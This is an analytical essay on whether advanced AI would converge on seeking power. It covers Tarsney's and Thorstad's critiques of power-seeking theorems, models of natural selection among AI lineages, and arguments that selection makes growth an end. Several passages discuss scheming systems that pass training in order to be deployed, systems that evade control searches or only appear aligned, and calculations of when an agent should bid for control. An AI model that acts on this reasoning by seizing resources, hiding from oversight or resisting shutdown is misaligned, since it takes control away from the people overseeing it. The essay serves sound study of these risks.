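Tarsney sets out to find what is true in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He describes an agent's position by the *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. Roughly, an agent with a wider range of lotteries has more power. He then considers a random agent, about whose utilities one assumes only three things: no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, no pattern of utilities is impossible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. "Wider range" can have four meanings, which lead to different predictions:

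| What position X offers compared with Y | How often a random agent prefers X |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in Y, and others | More than half the time |
| Every lottery in Y, with room to improve on each in any direction | Always |
| Every lottery in Y and others, once one swaps some outcomes | At least half the time |
| Every lottery in Y with room to improve on each, once one swaps some outcomes | More than half the time |

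As an example of the second row, suppose an agent can aim for one of three outcomes, with a 60 per cent chance of getting it and a 20 per cent chance of getting each of the others. More computing power would change these figures to 80, 10 and 10. Every agent with any preference among the three outcomes would gain from this. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power often have roughly this effect, though he admits that the comparison idealises them. Survival fits the first row, because if a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, staying alive takes away none of its options.

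Most choices don't fit any row, because each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Suppose some friends will choose a restaurant by drawing one of four names from a hat. Before the draw, one friend may either remove a name or add two extra slips for one restaurant. Removing a name gives each of the other three a one-in-three chance. Adding two slips gives that restaurant a three-in-six chance and each of the others a one-in-six chance.

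Someone who likes every restaurant except one should remove that restaurant's name, which guarantees a good meal. Adding slips for another restaurant would leave a one-in-six chance of a bad meal. Someone who likes only one restaurant should add slips for it, which raises the chance of eating there to one in two, compared with one in three after removing another name. Which privilege gives more power therefore depends on what the person wants. Tarsney uses an example with this structure to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

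The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better position, whatever it wants, and *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive. Convergence therefore predicts much less about an agent in a world where many agents hold power, and where seeking more is risky or means giving up a quiet life, than about an agent that has a good chance of controlling everything. Even absolute power need not take anything from others. If several friends would each accept whatever pizza toppings another suggested, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

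### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad breaks the argument that AI will seize power into claims that people often treat as one:

1. *Goal realisation*: certain things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

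Premise 4 falls between the second and third claims, because an expansive agent has to keep acquiring resources but need not disempower anyone. The first claim is the least controversial, and Tarsney's second row gives a precise version of it for resources that improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, whatever they are.

The step from the first claim to the second fails if, for the agent, the drawbacks of acquiring resources outweigh the benefits. A common reply is that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. That is true of drawbacks such as delay, which mattered so much to the milk planner, but less true of energy use. If better engineering halves the energy needed to build a solar farm, the farm becomes a better investment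 for both the freight system and the antibiotic system.

Thorstad's own objection to this step, which also underlies his bank-robbery example, is that agents usually have several goals. But having many goals restrains an agent only if acquiring resources would damage something it values. *Instrumental convergence* predicts that a superintelligence would care about many strange things, perhaps millions, none of which would be best served by keeping people happy and free. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a restraint must also be worth more to the agent than the resources it gives up. If leaving a forest alone is worth 100 to a machine and the timber is worth 80, the machine will leave it alone. But a new use for timber could raise the timber's value to 8,000, and the machine would then cut the forest down. This would not happen with a machine that refused to cut down the forest no matter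 how valuable the timber became.

Thorstad argues that the third claim requires showing much more than a desire for resources. Almost everyone pursues money, but hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, and most people wouldn't want it even if they could get it. *Instrumental convergence* replies that a superintelligence with open-ended goals would prefer not to share the universe, because every rival would leave fewer resources for those goals. Even a coalition of such systems would have a reason to keep newcomers out. The reply works for agents that have goals no amount of resources could satisfy and no other goal holding them back, but it doesn't show how common such agents would be.

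Thorstad also makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The first is that they support a different premise, because a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that agents would try to take control. Avoiding shutdown would help an agent that was already trying to take control, but it would equally help an agent that wanted to save the whales. Keeping one's options open also doesn't obviously require taking over the world.

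The second objection is about how to count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. In the example of the two doors, suppose the left door leads to ten rooms for counting sheep instead of to A. By the same reasoning as before, the left door is now better with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent. If this reasoning is right, people could make dangerous machines safe by offering them Dreamland. But a sensible agent might value all ten rooms about equally, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose.

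The reply to Thorstad's objection is to count only differences that agents are likely to care about. Dreamland's ten rooms all leave the outside world as it was, while a machine with a factory could change the world in thousands of ways. For a system whose goals concern freight or antibiotics, Dreamland is therefore a single, useless outcome. This reply works for machines whose goals concern the outside world, as the goals that developers find useful usually do, but the result no longer covers all possible goals.

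The third objection is that one can learn little about how an agent will behave by reordering its values. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more reorderings that favour crime, yet it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad thinks that capable machines trained on reasonably good data would similarly avoid the worst values, and not just by luck.

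Training doesn't pick goals at random, but it doesn't always produce the intended ones. Thorstad describes a simple system that learned to open chests with keys in a game, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. That is plausible for mistakes that come from misunderstanding, but a system can understand what its developers intended and still pursue a different goal. Theorems about random goals don't show how often that will happen. They are most useful as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how developers trained a system.

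### Whether the pull towards resources grows with capability

The claim that agents with different goals converge on the same means therefore holds for a large class of agents, but not for all rational ones. Acquiring resources is a good strategy for agents that care about results in the outside world, can keep using more resources, lose little by waiting and have no strong objection to the methods. The freight and antibiotic systems could both belong to this class. A system has reason to avoid shutdown under fewer conditions, since it needs only an unfinished goal and no successor that would pursue that goal equally well.

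Greater capability should make acquisition more attractive in two ways, by raising the chance that an attempt succeeds and by increasing what the agent can do with the resources. An extension of the door example can show how much this matters. Suppose an agent can live peacefully and choose the best of *m* outcomes, or make a bid for control. The bid succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the agent can choose the best of *n* other outcomes. If it fails, the agent gets an outcome worth 0. If the other utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of agents that should make the bid is

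pᵐ × n / (n + m).

If there is only one peaceful outcome, a weak agent with a 20 per cent chance of success and three outcomes to gain should bid for control in only 15 per cent of cases, while a strong agent with a 90 per cent chance and 99 outcomes to gain should do so in about 89 per cent. But capability can also improve the peaceful alternative. If the strong agent could choose among ten outcomes through trade and ordinary work, its share falls to about 32 per cent, because it can probably find one that it likes nearly as much as anything control would bring. A 10 per cent risk of losing everything is then usually not worth taking.

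This calculation assumes a limit on how good an outcome can be, and the answer changes for goals without such a limit. Suppose a machine could either get 1 per cent of the available resources by trade or try to seize all of them, with a 90 per cent chance of success and nothing if it failed. If it values paperclips in proportion to their number, and can make them in proportion to its resources, it should try to seize everything, even if the chance of success were only 2 per cent. If 1 per cent of the resources is enough to achieve its goal completely, it should trade. As technology improves, a machine with such a limited goal will need even less, while the paperclip machine will find more ways to use whatever it can get.

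## Whether natural selection would act on advanced AI

An AI system with a limited goal may have no reason to expand, but such systems could become rare if those that do expand leave more successors. Whether this could happen depends on how AI systems multiply and on who or what determines which ones do.

### Three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that together produce natural selection:

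- *Variation*: the individuals in a population differ.
- *Inheritance*: offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences.
- *Different rates of spread*: some variants survive and multiply more than others.

None of these three conditions requires genes or living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three. Whether they do depends on what counts as an individual.

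Model versions meet the conditions most clearly. Developers release models that differ in many ways, and a new version usually inherits much from an older one. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as inheriting from earlier ones, because developers reuse designs and data that worked before. Versions also spread unequally. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel notes that the most popular language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, have millions of downloads, while the least popular have none.

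Copies of a single version don't meet the conditions for natural selection, because they don't vary. If a fire destroys half of the Rotterdam company's 10,000 identical freight systems, the population shrinks but its traits stay the same.

Agents built on the same model can still differ, because users give them different instructions, tools and memories. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their agents not to break the law and others telling them not to get *caught* breaking it. If agents with the second instruction earn more and competitors copy it, that instruction spreads without any change to the model.

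The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, that a population can also meet the conditions only weakly. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, so a lineage's traits disappear when it dies out, but companies also borrow from their rivals. Hendrycks's own example is the web browser. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 but stayed in the browser business by moving to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as the winner, Google's Chrome. Boudry and Friederich think that such borrowing mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. It does weaken selection between companies, but it can make a successful trait spread faster.

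### The Price equation

Hendrycks bases the conditions on an equation that George Price, an American population geneticist, published in 1970. Let *z* be the amount of some trait that an individual has, and *w* the number of successors it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, E also means an average, and Δ means a change from one round to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

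The first part, the covariance Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second part, transmission, measures how far successors differ from the individuals they came from, whether through copying errors or deliberate redesign.

Suppose two designs of freight system are equally common, and one of them seeks resources. Let *z* be 1 for that design and 0 for the other, so that the average of *z* is the resource-seeking share. If the resource-seeking design leaves 1.2 copies for every 1 the other leaves, the average is 1.1 copies, and the covariance is 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The transmission part is zero if copying is faithful. The share therefore rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50 per cent to 54.5 per cent. After 25 rounds it would be about 99 per cent.

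If buyers instead distrust resource-seeking systems and order 1.2 copies of the other design for every resource-seeking copy, the covariance becomes −0.05. The resource-seeking share then falls to 45.5 per cent, although the machines are the same in both cases.

Developers can also act on transmission. If the resource-seeking design still spreads 1.2 times as fast, but developers find and remove the trait in one in twelve new copies, the two parts of the equation cancel and the share stays at 50 per cent. If they remove it from one in six, the share falls towards zero.

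The equation holds for any population as a matter of arithmetic, so it can't predict which design will spread. Predicting that requires knowing what determines how many copies each design leaves.

### Competition or domestication

Hendrycks argues that competition among developers would favour selfish systems. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An agent willing to break the law when it can escape punishment has all of a law-abiding agent's options, plus illegal ones. A system that a company relies on for its daily work is hard to switch off, so it will tend to outlast one that the company can easily switch off. Companies and countries that hold back lose ground to those that don't. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful ones will still supply the market.

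Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. He compares Deep Blue, which followed rules that people could inspect, with the deep-learning systems that later outperformed it, whose decisions are much harder to explain. The comparison shows developers giving up transparency for performance, which suggests that they would be slower to notice selfishness in an AI system, though it doesn't show that they select for it.

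Boudry and Friederich accept that selection may act on AI but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people control which animals breed. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient. That process meets Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little importance in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection occurs in both cases but produces very different traits.

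They don't claim that domestication guarantees safety. Some breeders bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over their reproduction.

Heylighen makes a similar case from the history of technology. People keep a tool because it is useful to them, not because it can survive and reproduce on its own, so Heylighen expects AI systems to become submissive, even sycophantic. He worries that a chatbot could agree with a user's delusions and make them worse.

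But a system can be useful to its buyer because it seeks resources. A freight company's owner might well prefer the design that wins contracts and takes over warehouses. Hendrycks makes this point when he says that an agent with more influence will serve its creator better. The buyer may also not suffer the harm the system causes. If an agent earns its owner an extra $100 a day and does $300 of damage to the neighbours, it will sell well unless the law makes the owner pay. Domestication can therefore produce expansive systems when buyers profit from expansion.

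The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises without human control. But they find the comparison with farm animals falsely reassuring. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to manage, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, the advantage that lets people manage cows. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control.

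Chess computers are weak evidence here because they can act only on the board. A freight system that plans, buys and negotiates could use the same skills on its supervisors if it had a motive, though Boudry is right that skill alone wouldn't give it one.

The three also object that AI systems are easy to copy and that many different users now shape them, so nobody is in charge of the breeding. Boudry replies that nobody was in charge of dog breeding either. Thousands of breeders with different tastes bred dogs for different traits, and he argues that similar variety among AI users makes it less likely that one type of AI will take over. This is a good argument against convergence where buyers want different things, but it is weaker within a single market, where most buyers want to make money.

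Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. If a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 jobs, a developer who watches 10,000 jobs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Customers who then give it a billion jobs can expect about 10,000 disasters. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants the risk but points out that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, a dog that rarely bites usually hurts one person when it does, while thousands of copies of one AI model can fail on the same day.

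### When people repair the systems that help them

Shared failures can also benefit people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model competition between AI *lineages*, each a family of systems with the same inherited policy, such as the products of one training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from a few months to a year. In normal generations, each system either uses all its resources to multiply, which Lo and Zhao call *self-directed* behaviour, or gives up a fraction *c* of them to provide a service to people, which they call *aligned* behaviour.

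Helping humanity in general gives a lineage no advantage over others, because every lineage benefits from richer and healthier customers, including lineages that did nothing to help. To gain an advantage, the helpful lineage has to be rewarded in particular. In the model, this can happen after a shock, such as a fault in the shared software, which strikes a whole lineage with probability *p* in each generation. People then restore an aligned system with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.

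A lineage's size is multiplied by some factor in each generation, and a single factor of zero ends it for good. Aligned behaviour therefore works like insurance. It slows growth in normal times but leaves the lineage with something after a shock. If people offer only restoration, and no rewards in normal times, the share of aligned behaviour that gives the fastest long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1),

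or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Here *h* is the AI lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it, and *s* is above one half. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a service that takes 10 per cent of a system's resources, the formula gives:

| How accurately people target restoration (s) | AI's own capacity to restore itself (h) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
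| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

In the first row, the lineage grows 2 per cent more slowly in normal generations than a purely self-directed rival, but the rival disappears at the first shock. The table also shows the two ways this protection fails. If people often restore the wrong systems, self-directed ones are restored too, without having grown more slowly. If AI lineages can restore themselves, they don't need people to do it.

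Lo and Zhao expect both problems to grow. Checking how systems behave takes effort, and people who don't do it still share the benefits, so careful targeting may die out. AI lineages may devote resources to restoring themselves. Even if they don't, the AI population can grow until a limited human repair effort is spread too thinly to matter.

Rewards in normal times would work better than repairs alone. Selection favours complete alignment if people target the rewards perfectly and give aligned systems enough to offset the service, which in this example is 10 per cent of what a system normally earns for its own multiplication.

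The model assumes that systems in a lineage choose independently, which is doubtful for copies of one AI model that respond alike. If the whole lineage makes the same choice, mixing policies no longer spreads the risk, and selection favours whichever pure policy has the higher average logarithm of growth. With the figures in the second row of the table, that policy is complete self-direction, so the aligned share falls from 15 per cent to zero. Even where selection favours some alignment, Lo and Zhao find that it may be too little for humans to survive.

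### What could weaken or stop selection

Near-perfect copying of goals would leave natural selection without new variants to act on. Boudry and Friederich note that cells, after proofreading and repair, make at most about one error per ten billion letters of DNA. Machines could do much better by checking each copy against the original. If an undetected change of goal happened once in 10¹⁵ copies, a billion machines that each replaced themselves a thousand times would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing even one such change. Most computer viruses multiply without evolving because they have no source of mutations.

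Even near-perfect copying may not prevent selection over a long period. If one system in a million changed and had the same 1.2-fold advantage as before, its descendants would make up half the population after about 76 rounds. Faithful copying also doesn't prevent selection among goals that already differ, just as pizza could take over the street of restaurants without any cook changing cuisine.

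Copying a goal is also harder than copying a file. A system that designs a more intelligent successor may have to translate its goal into a new understanding of the world, the difficulty Taylor raised. Goals may depend on experience too. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that AI motivations will keep evolving after release, particularly as systems gain better memory, continual learning and communication with one another. Two machines with identical software could then develop different goals.

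Coordination could remove the differences in how fast systems spread. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global cooperation could stop the competition that drives selection. Müller and his co-authors want centralised human control over AI reproduction, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

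The reason for demanding complete control is that partial control can favour the systems that evade it. If some AI systems escaped and quadrupled in number between searches, and each search removed 90 per cent of ordinary copies but only half of those good at hiding, the ordinary copies would shrink to 40 per cent of their number each time while the hiders doubled. If one in a thousand were good at hiding at the start, about three in four would be after five searches. A search that removed 90 per cent of both kinds would shrink the whole population without favouring the hiders. Lo and Zhao find a similar effect for systems still under human control, where very strong penalties can favour systems that evade control or only appear to be aligned when evaluation is imperfect.

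Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that return to the wild. But Boudry doubts that it would end in catastrophe. Computer viruses and their opponents have been adapting to each other for decades without either side winning for good, and people would have obedient AI systems to help hunt the feral ones. That comparison is less reassuring for systems that can plan, since a virus can't anticipate what its opponents will try next. Boudry and Friederich also think that even in the wild, intelligent systems might direct their own evolution by explicit criteria instead of evolving blindly.

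A singleton could stop competition between lineages. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that unguided evolution might eliminate every kind of being that people care about, and that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Such a policy would change which agents prosper, and he thought only a singleton could enforce it. Hendrycks thinks a single dominant AI is unlikely at the outset, because he expects abilities to improve gradually and users to want many specialised systems.

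A singleton made of many parts would also have to watch for internal selection. If it gave each department a budget in proportion to its size the year before, the departments best at growing would gradually take over. It could avoid this by setting budgets according to its goal. But it would still have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without the selection pressure, so a singleton with the goal of making paperclips would still expand.

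### Selection inside a single system

Training can produce selection without a population of competing machines. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems under pressure to survive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes selection among *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a system that influence what it does. A robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. If this earns a high reward, training strengthens the pattern, which then has more influence over the robot's behaviour.

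Developers decide how a freight system is scored in training, so training reinforces a tendency to gather processors only if doing so improves the score. In competition between lineages, the same tendency would spread whenever it led to more copies. That competition can also continue for as long as the lineages exist, whereas selection by training stops when training ends.

But the score depends on behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers train the freight system on practice jobs and reward it for punctual deliveries and high customer ratings. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three types of motivation that could all earn the highest possible reward:

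- A *fitness-seeker* wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence.
- A *schemer* wants something that it can get only later, such as a thousand warehouses in thirty years, and performs well so that developers will deploy it.
- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives, such as punctuality on some jobs and flattery on others, that happen to add up to a high score.

All three types are equally likely to get a perfect score, so the score doesn't help developers tell which one they have made. Which type emerges therefore depends on the patterns that training tends to form. After release, the three may act very differently. The schemer will probably seek power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal, while the kludge may carry on much as it did in training.

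The motive that developers intended may do worse than any of these. If customers give higher ratings when the system conceals a delay, an honest system will score lower, and training will select against what the developers wanted even though they control every step.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system might hide its selfishness from the people breeding it, but object that this explanation of how selfishness arises is circular, because the system must already be selfish. But a schemer doesn't have to be selfish. It needs only a goal that deployment would serve, which gives it an instrumental reason to pass the tests. Boudry and Friederich can fairly reply that this isn't natural selection, because no trait has built up over many generations. Scheming is therefore a separate route to the behaviour that Hendrycks fears, and breeders can't prevent it just by controlling reproduction.

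Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons why training might still remove schemers. A schemer may risk its influence for a better chance at its goal, for instance by trying to copy itself to another computer. It may also mistake a test for a real opportunity and give itself away. A kludge is a bundle of narrow motives, which may not cover a new situation. Varied training should therefore favour more general motives, such as fitness-seeking or scheming, while training with only a few kinds of reward could leave a kludge in place.

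The model leaves out the effect of a system reflecting on its own motives, which the follow-up post says might be the most important influence on them. The model is also harder to apply if systems keep learning after release. A pattern that persuades customers to use a system more could then gain influence within that system and also help the system's lineage spread, so training and competition would favour the same trait.

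## Whether selection would make growth an end in itself

Suppose selection acts on advanced AI systems and nobody stops it. Among AI systems that run freight, for example, those that expand leave more successors than those that don't, so after enough rounds nearly every surviving system expands. A survivor might want growth for its own sake, or it might want something else and find growth useful. The systems' ends would have converged on growth only if they want it for its own sake.

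Nick Land and the writer Anthony Berglas both expect ends to converge, but they disagree about which end would win. Berglas thinks it is simply to exist. Land thinks it is intelligence, or more exactly the drive to become more intelligent, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues the same.

### Land on means that become ends

Land thinks Omohundro's drives serve no further goal, though most people who discuss them treat them as means to one. In "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he writes that every final goal nature has produced came about through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", where hypertrophy means overgrowth. On this view, parents first cared for children because caring helped genes spread, and caring then grew from a means into something parents want for its own sake.

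Pollack thinks this may be true of honour, justice and love. Land then claims that nobody who looks outside nature for a higher purpose has any prospect of finding one. Pollack objects that this claim is a statement of faith.

Someone who accepts both steps can still resist the conclusion, because if means keep turning into ends, new ends will keep appearing. A taste for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit, and now they bake wedding cakes. This process could explain how one species came to value cakes, chess and friendship, but only selection could reduce that list to a single item.

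Land's other main argument, in "Will-to-Think", concerns what an intelligent agent would choose. It adapts a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he foresees the killing and opposes it. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might change his values in ways he couldn't predict without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi must either trust intelligence above everything else or refuse the pill. He argues that refusing undermines itself, because someone who doesn't trust thought can't use it to defend the refusal. In his view, only the side that trusts intelligence can think its position through, and he asks which side is likely to win.

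One reader objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what preserving his values would mean. Taylor, who also thinks Land is overconfident, replied that working this out would in practice change Gandhi's values too. It might, but an agent can take that risk into account.

Suppose a doctor cares only about treating malaria. The pill would double the work she can do in the rest of her career, but with a 30 per cent chance that she would stop caring about malaria. If she takes it, she can expect 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 careers' worth of malaria treatment, so she should take it. If the chance were 60 per cent, she could expect only 0.8, so she should refuse. If she has 40 years left and could spend one of them finding a version with a 5 per cent risk, she should do that, because she could then expect about 1.85. She relies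 on reasoning in all three cases, but she doesn't have to value intelligence for its own sake in any of them.

### Berglas on existence

In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that every agent's one ultimate goal is to exist in a competitive world. An apple tree's genes persist because people look after trees that bear juicy fruit, but making apples is not the tree's goal. A machine that makes paperclips is in the same position, since its owners would switch it off if it stopped making them.

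Berglas expects that a goal such as making paperclips would not last once people lost control of the machines. He imagines several superintelligent machines that make paperclips, one of which loses that goal through an error. Because it no longer uses resources on paperclips, it becomes better at surviving than the others and eventually displaces them. He compares giving a machine a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can keep the pencil up for a long time, but a slight disturbance will eventually knock it over, and it won't stand up again by itself.

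Berglas uses "goal" both for what an agent aims at and for whatever explains why it still exists. He is right that a toaster that doesn't make toast gets thrown away, but the toaster isn't trying to avoid that. Readers of his essay made a similar point about Deep Blue, which chose chess moves without considering its own survival. They added that programmers can build a machine to do one job and then shut itself down.

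If "everything has the goal of existing" means only that whatever lasts must have been able to last, it is true even of rocks. Berglas makes a stronger claim in the story about the paperclip machines, predicting which *aims* would remain. Whether that prediction holds depends on the surroundings. For example, an apple tree that stopped putting sugar into fruit would do worse in an orchard, because farmers would cut it down.

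The goal "to exist" is also ambiguous, because it does not specify what a machine would preserve. Berglas notes that a program that rewrites itself stops running the old version, so one could describe self-improvement as suicide. He expects selection to favour machines that rewrite themselves anyway. But a machine that aimed to preserve its lineage would accept the rewrite, while one that aimed to preserve its present code would refuse.

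### The case in the April 2026 essay

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a more limited claim. It grants that a brilliant paperclip machine is possible, and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. But it argues that in a rich environment where agents improve themselves and compete, agents have a steady advantage if their goals directly involve intelligence, keeping options open and understanding the world. The argument has three main premises.

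The first is that *keeping a narrow goal takes extra work*. Like its rivals, a paperclip machine has to learn enough physics and strategy to defeat its competitors. But it must also keep the concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of matter changes, refuse redesigns that would make its motives more adaptable, and keep track of how its plans relate to making paperclips. A rival whose only goal is greater capability can skip this work. The author expects even a small difference to matter in a ruthless competition.

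The second is that *goals change as concepts change*, as in Taylor's obliqueness thesis. The author relies mainly on selection to explain why these changes should lead towards more intelligence.

The third is that *human values are weak evidence* for the same pattern. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants mapped the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The desire for status somehow led to rockets and abstract mathematics. The author accepts that people still care a lot about food and romance, but argues that their old drives developed into something new once they had general intelligence.

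Human history supports the idea that goals stretch, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that selection makes them converge on growth. The author's own examples include birth control and monasteries, which both show intelligent agents choosing to have fewer descendants than they could. A defender can answer that reliable contraception is only a few generations old, and that people who want large families may eventually outnumber the rest. That is possible, but it is a prediction about future human values, so it can't count as historical evidence.

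Land also points out that large brains were absent for most of the history of life, which suggests to him that it is very hard to keep a powerful mind serving a purpose outside itself, such as spreading genes. A commenter on the April essay suggested instead that, because brains use a lot of energy, a bigger one may not have been worth having until animals could learn from one another.

There is also a difficulty with treating intelligence as the end, as Land and the essay's author do. Suppose a machine grows fastest, at 10 per cent a year, when it devotes a fifth of its resources to thinking, and grows at only 8 per cent when it devotes half. A machine that loves thinking for its own sake might well devote half, and it would then fall behind. Intelligence would be one more goal that slows growth. The author denies that it is "just another arbitrary payload", since intelligence improves all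 other means, but that is a reason to develop it only as far as it helps with other goals. If selection singles out any end, it should be growth itself, with intelligence as a means.

The author lists five findings that would count against the essay:

- AI models perfectly preserve the literal targets of their training as they become more capable and their concepts change a great deal.
- Self-modifying systems protect the goals they inherited without drifting towards a general interest in having more options.
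- Agents that aim at intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AI systems.
- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before any relevant selection can act. The author says this would make the view much less comforting, even if it were right in the long run.

Arguments this sweeping rarely come with a list like this, and it is useful to have one. But the first test is easy to pass because it says "perfectly", so a model that kept 99 per cent of its target would not count against the essay. The second test would be hard to carry out. A machine whose goal is still paperclips and a machine whose goal is now options would both collect options, so an experimenter would have to find a choice in which collecting more options meant giving up paperclips for good.

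### How much a small cost matters

The essay doesn't estimate the cost of carrying a goal. To see how a small one could add up, suppose two machines start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The other spends 1 per cent of its income on paperclips and so grows at 9.9 per cent. After *t* years, the first leads by a factor of

e^((0.100 − 0.099) × t).

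After 100 years the lead is about 1.1 to 1. After 1,000 years it is 2.7 to 1, and after 10,000 years it is about 22,000 to 1. The paperclip machine keeps growing, but its share of the total shrinks to almost nothing, even if neither machine attacks the other.

However, nothing can grow at 10 per cent a year for 10,000 years. At that rate, a one-kilogram machine would outweigh the Milky Way in less than 1,000 years. The outcome therefore depends on how large the lead has become when the machines run out of new resources.

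Let *s* be the share of income that the slower machine spends on its goal, and let *N* be the factor by which the faster machine has grown by the time there is nothing left to claim. The faster machine needs ln N / g years to do this at a growth rate *g*. In that time the slower one, growing at (1 − s) × g, has multiplied its resources by N^(1 − s). The final lead is therefore

N / N^(1 − s) = N^s.

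The growth rate doesn't affect the result, because faster growth separates the machines sooner but also uses up the available room sooner, and the two effects cancel.

| Share of income spent on the goal | Lead after billion-fold growth | Lead after 10⁴⁰-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.2 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 8 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 50% | 32,000 to 1 | 10²⁰ to 1 |

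A machine that uses a tenth of its income to pursue its goal could end up with almost nothing, as the essay's author expects, but one that uses a thousandth would keep nearly half of everything, even after growing by a factor of 10⁴⁰. Differences in growth alone would therefore eliminate a goal only if pursuing it took a fairly large share of income. A modest lead could still be decisive if it let the larger machine conquer the smaller one.

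### Growing first and spending later

The paperclip machine could also avoid most of the disadvantage by expanding first and making paperclips later. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, made this argument in a blog post that *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates to September 2012. He imagined two civilisations that begin to spread through an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also spread at almost top speed if they build nothing for anyone's happiness until they have reached the most distant places they can.

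The Eudaimonians would still have to carry their goal with them. Shulman thought this burden would be tiny, because any machine that can cross space and copy itself must already carry an enormous amount of information. Instructions about what to do at the end might increase its storage by one part in a billion and slow its travel by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the differences due to luck.

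Shulman added that the machines could carry an order to obey later messages instead of the full instructions. This is a good answer to much of the essay's first premise. A paperclip machine doesn't need to relate every plan to paperclips while it is growing, because almost every plan is then a plan to get more resources. It can put off deciding exactly what counts as a paperclip until it is ready to make some, provided it keeps a good record of what the word meant.

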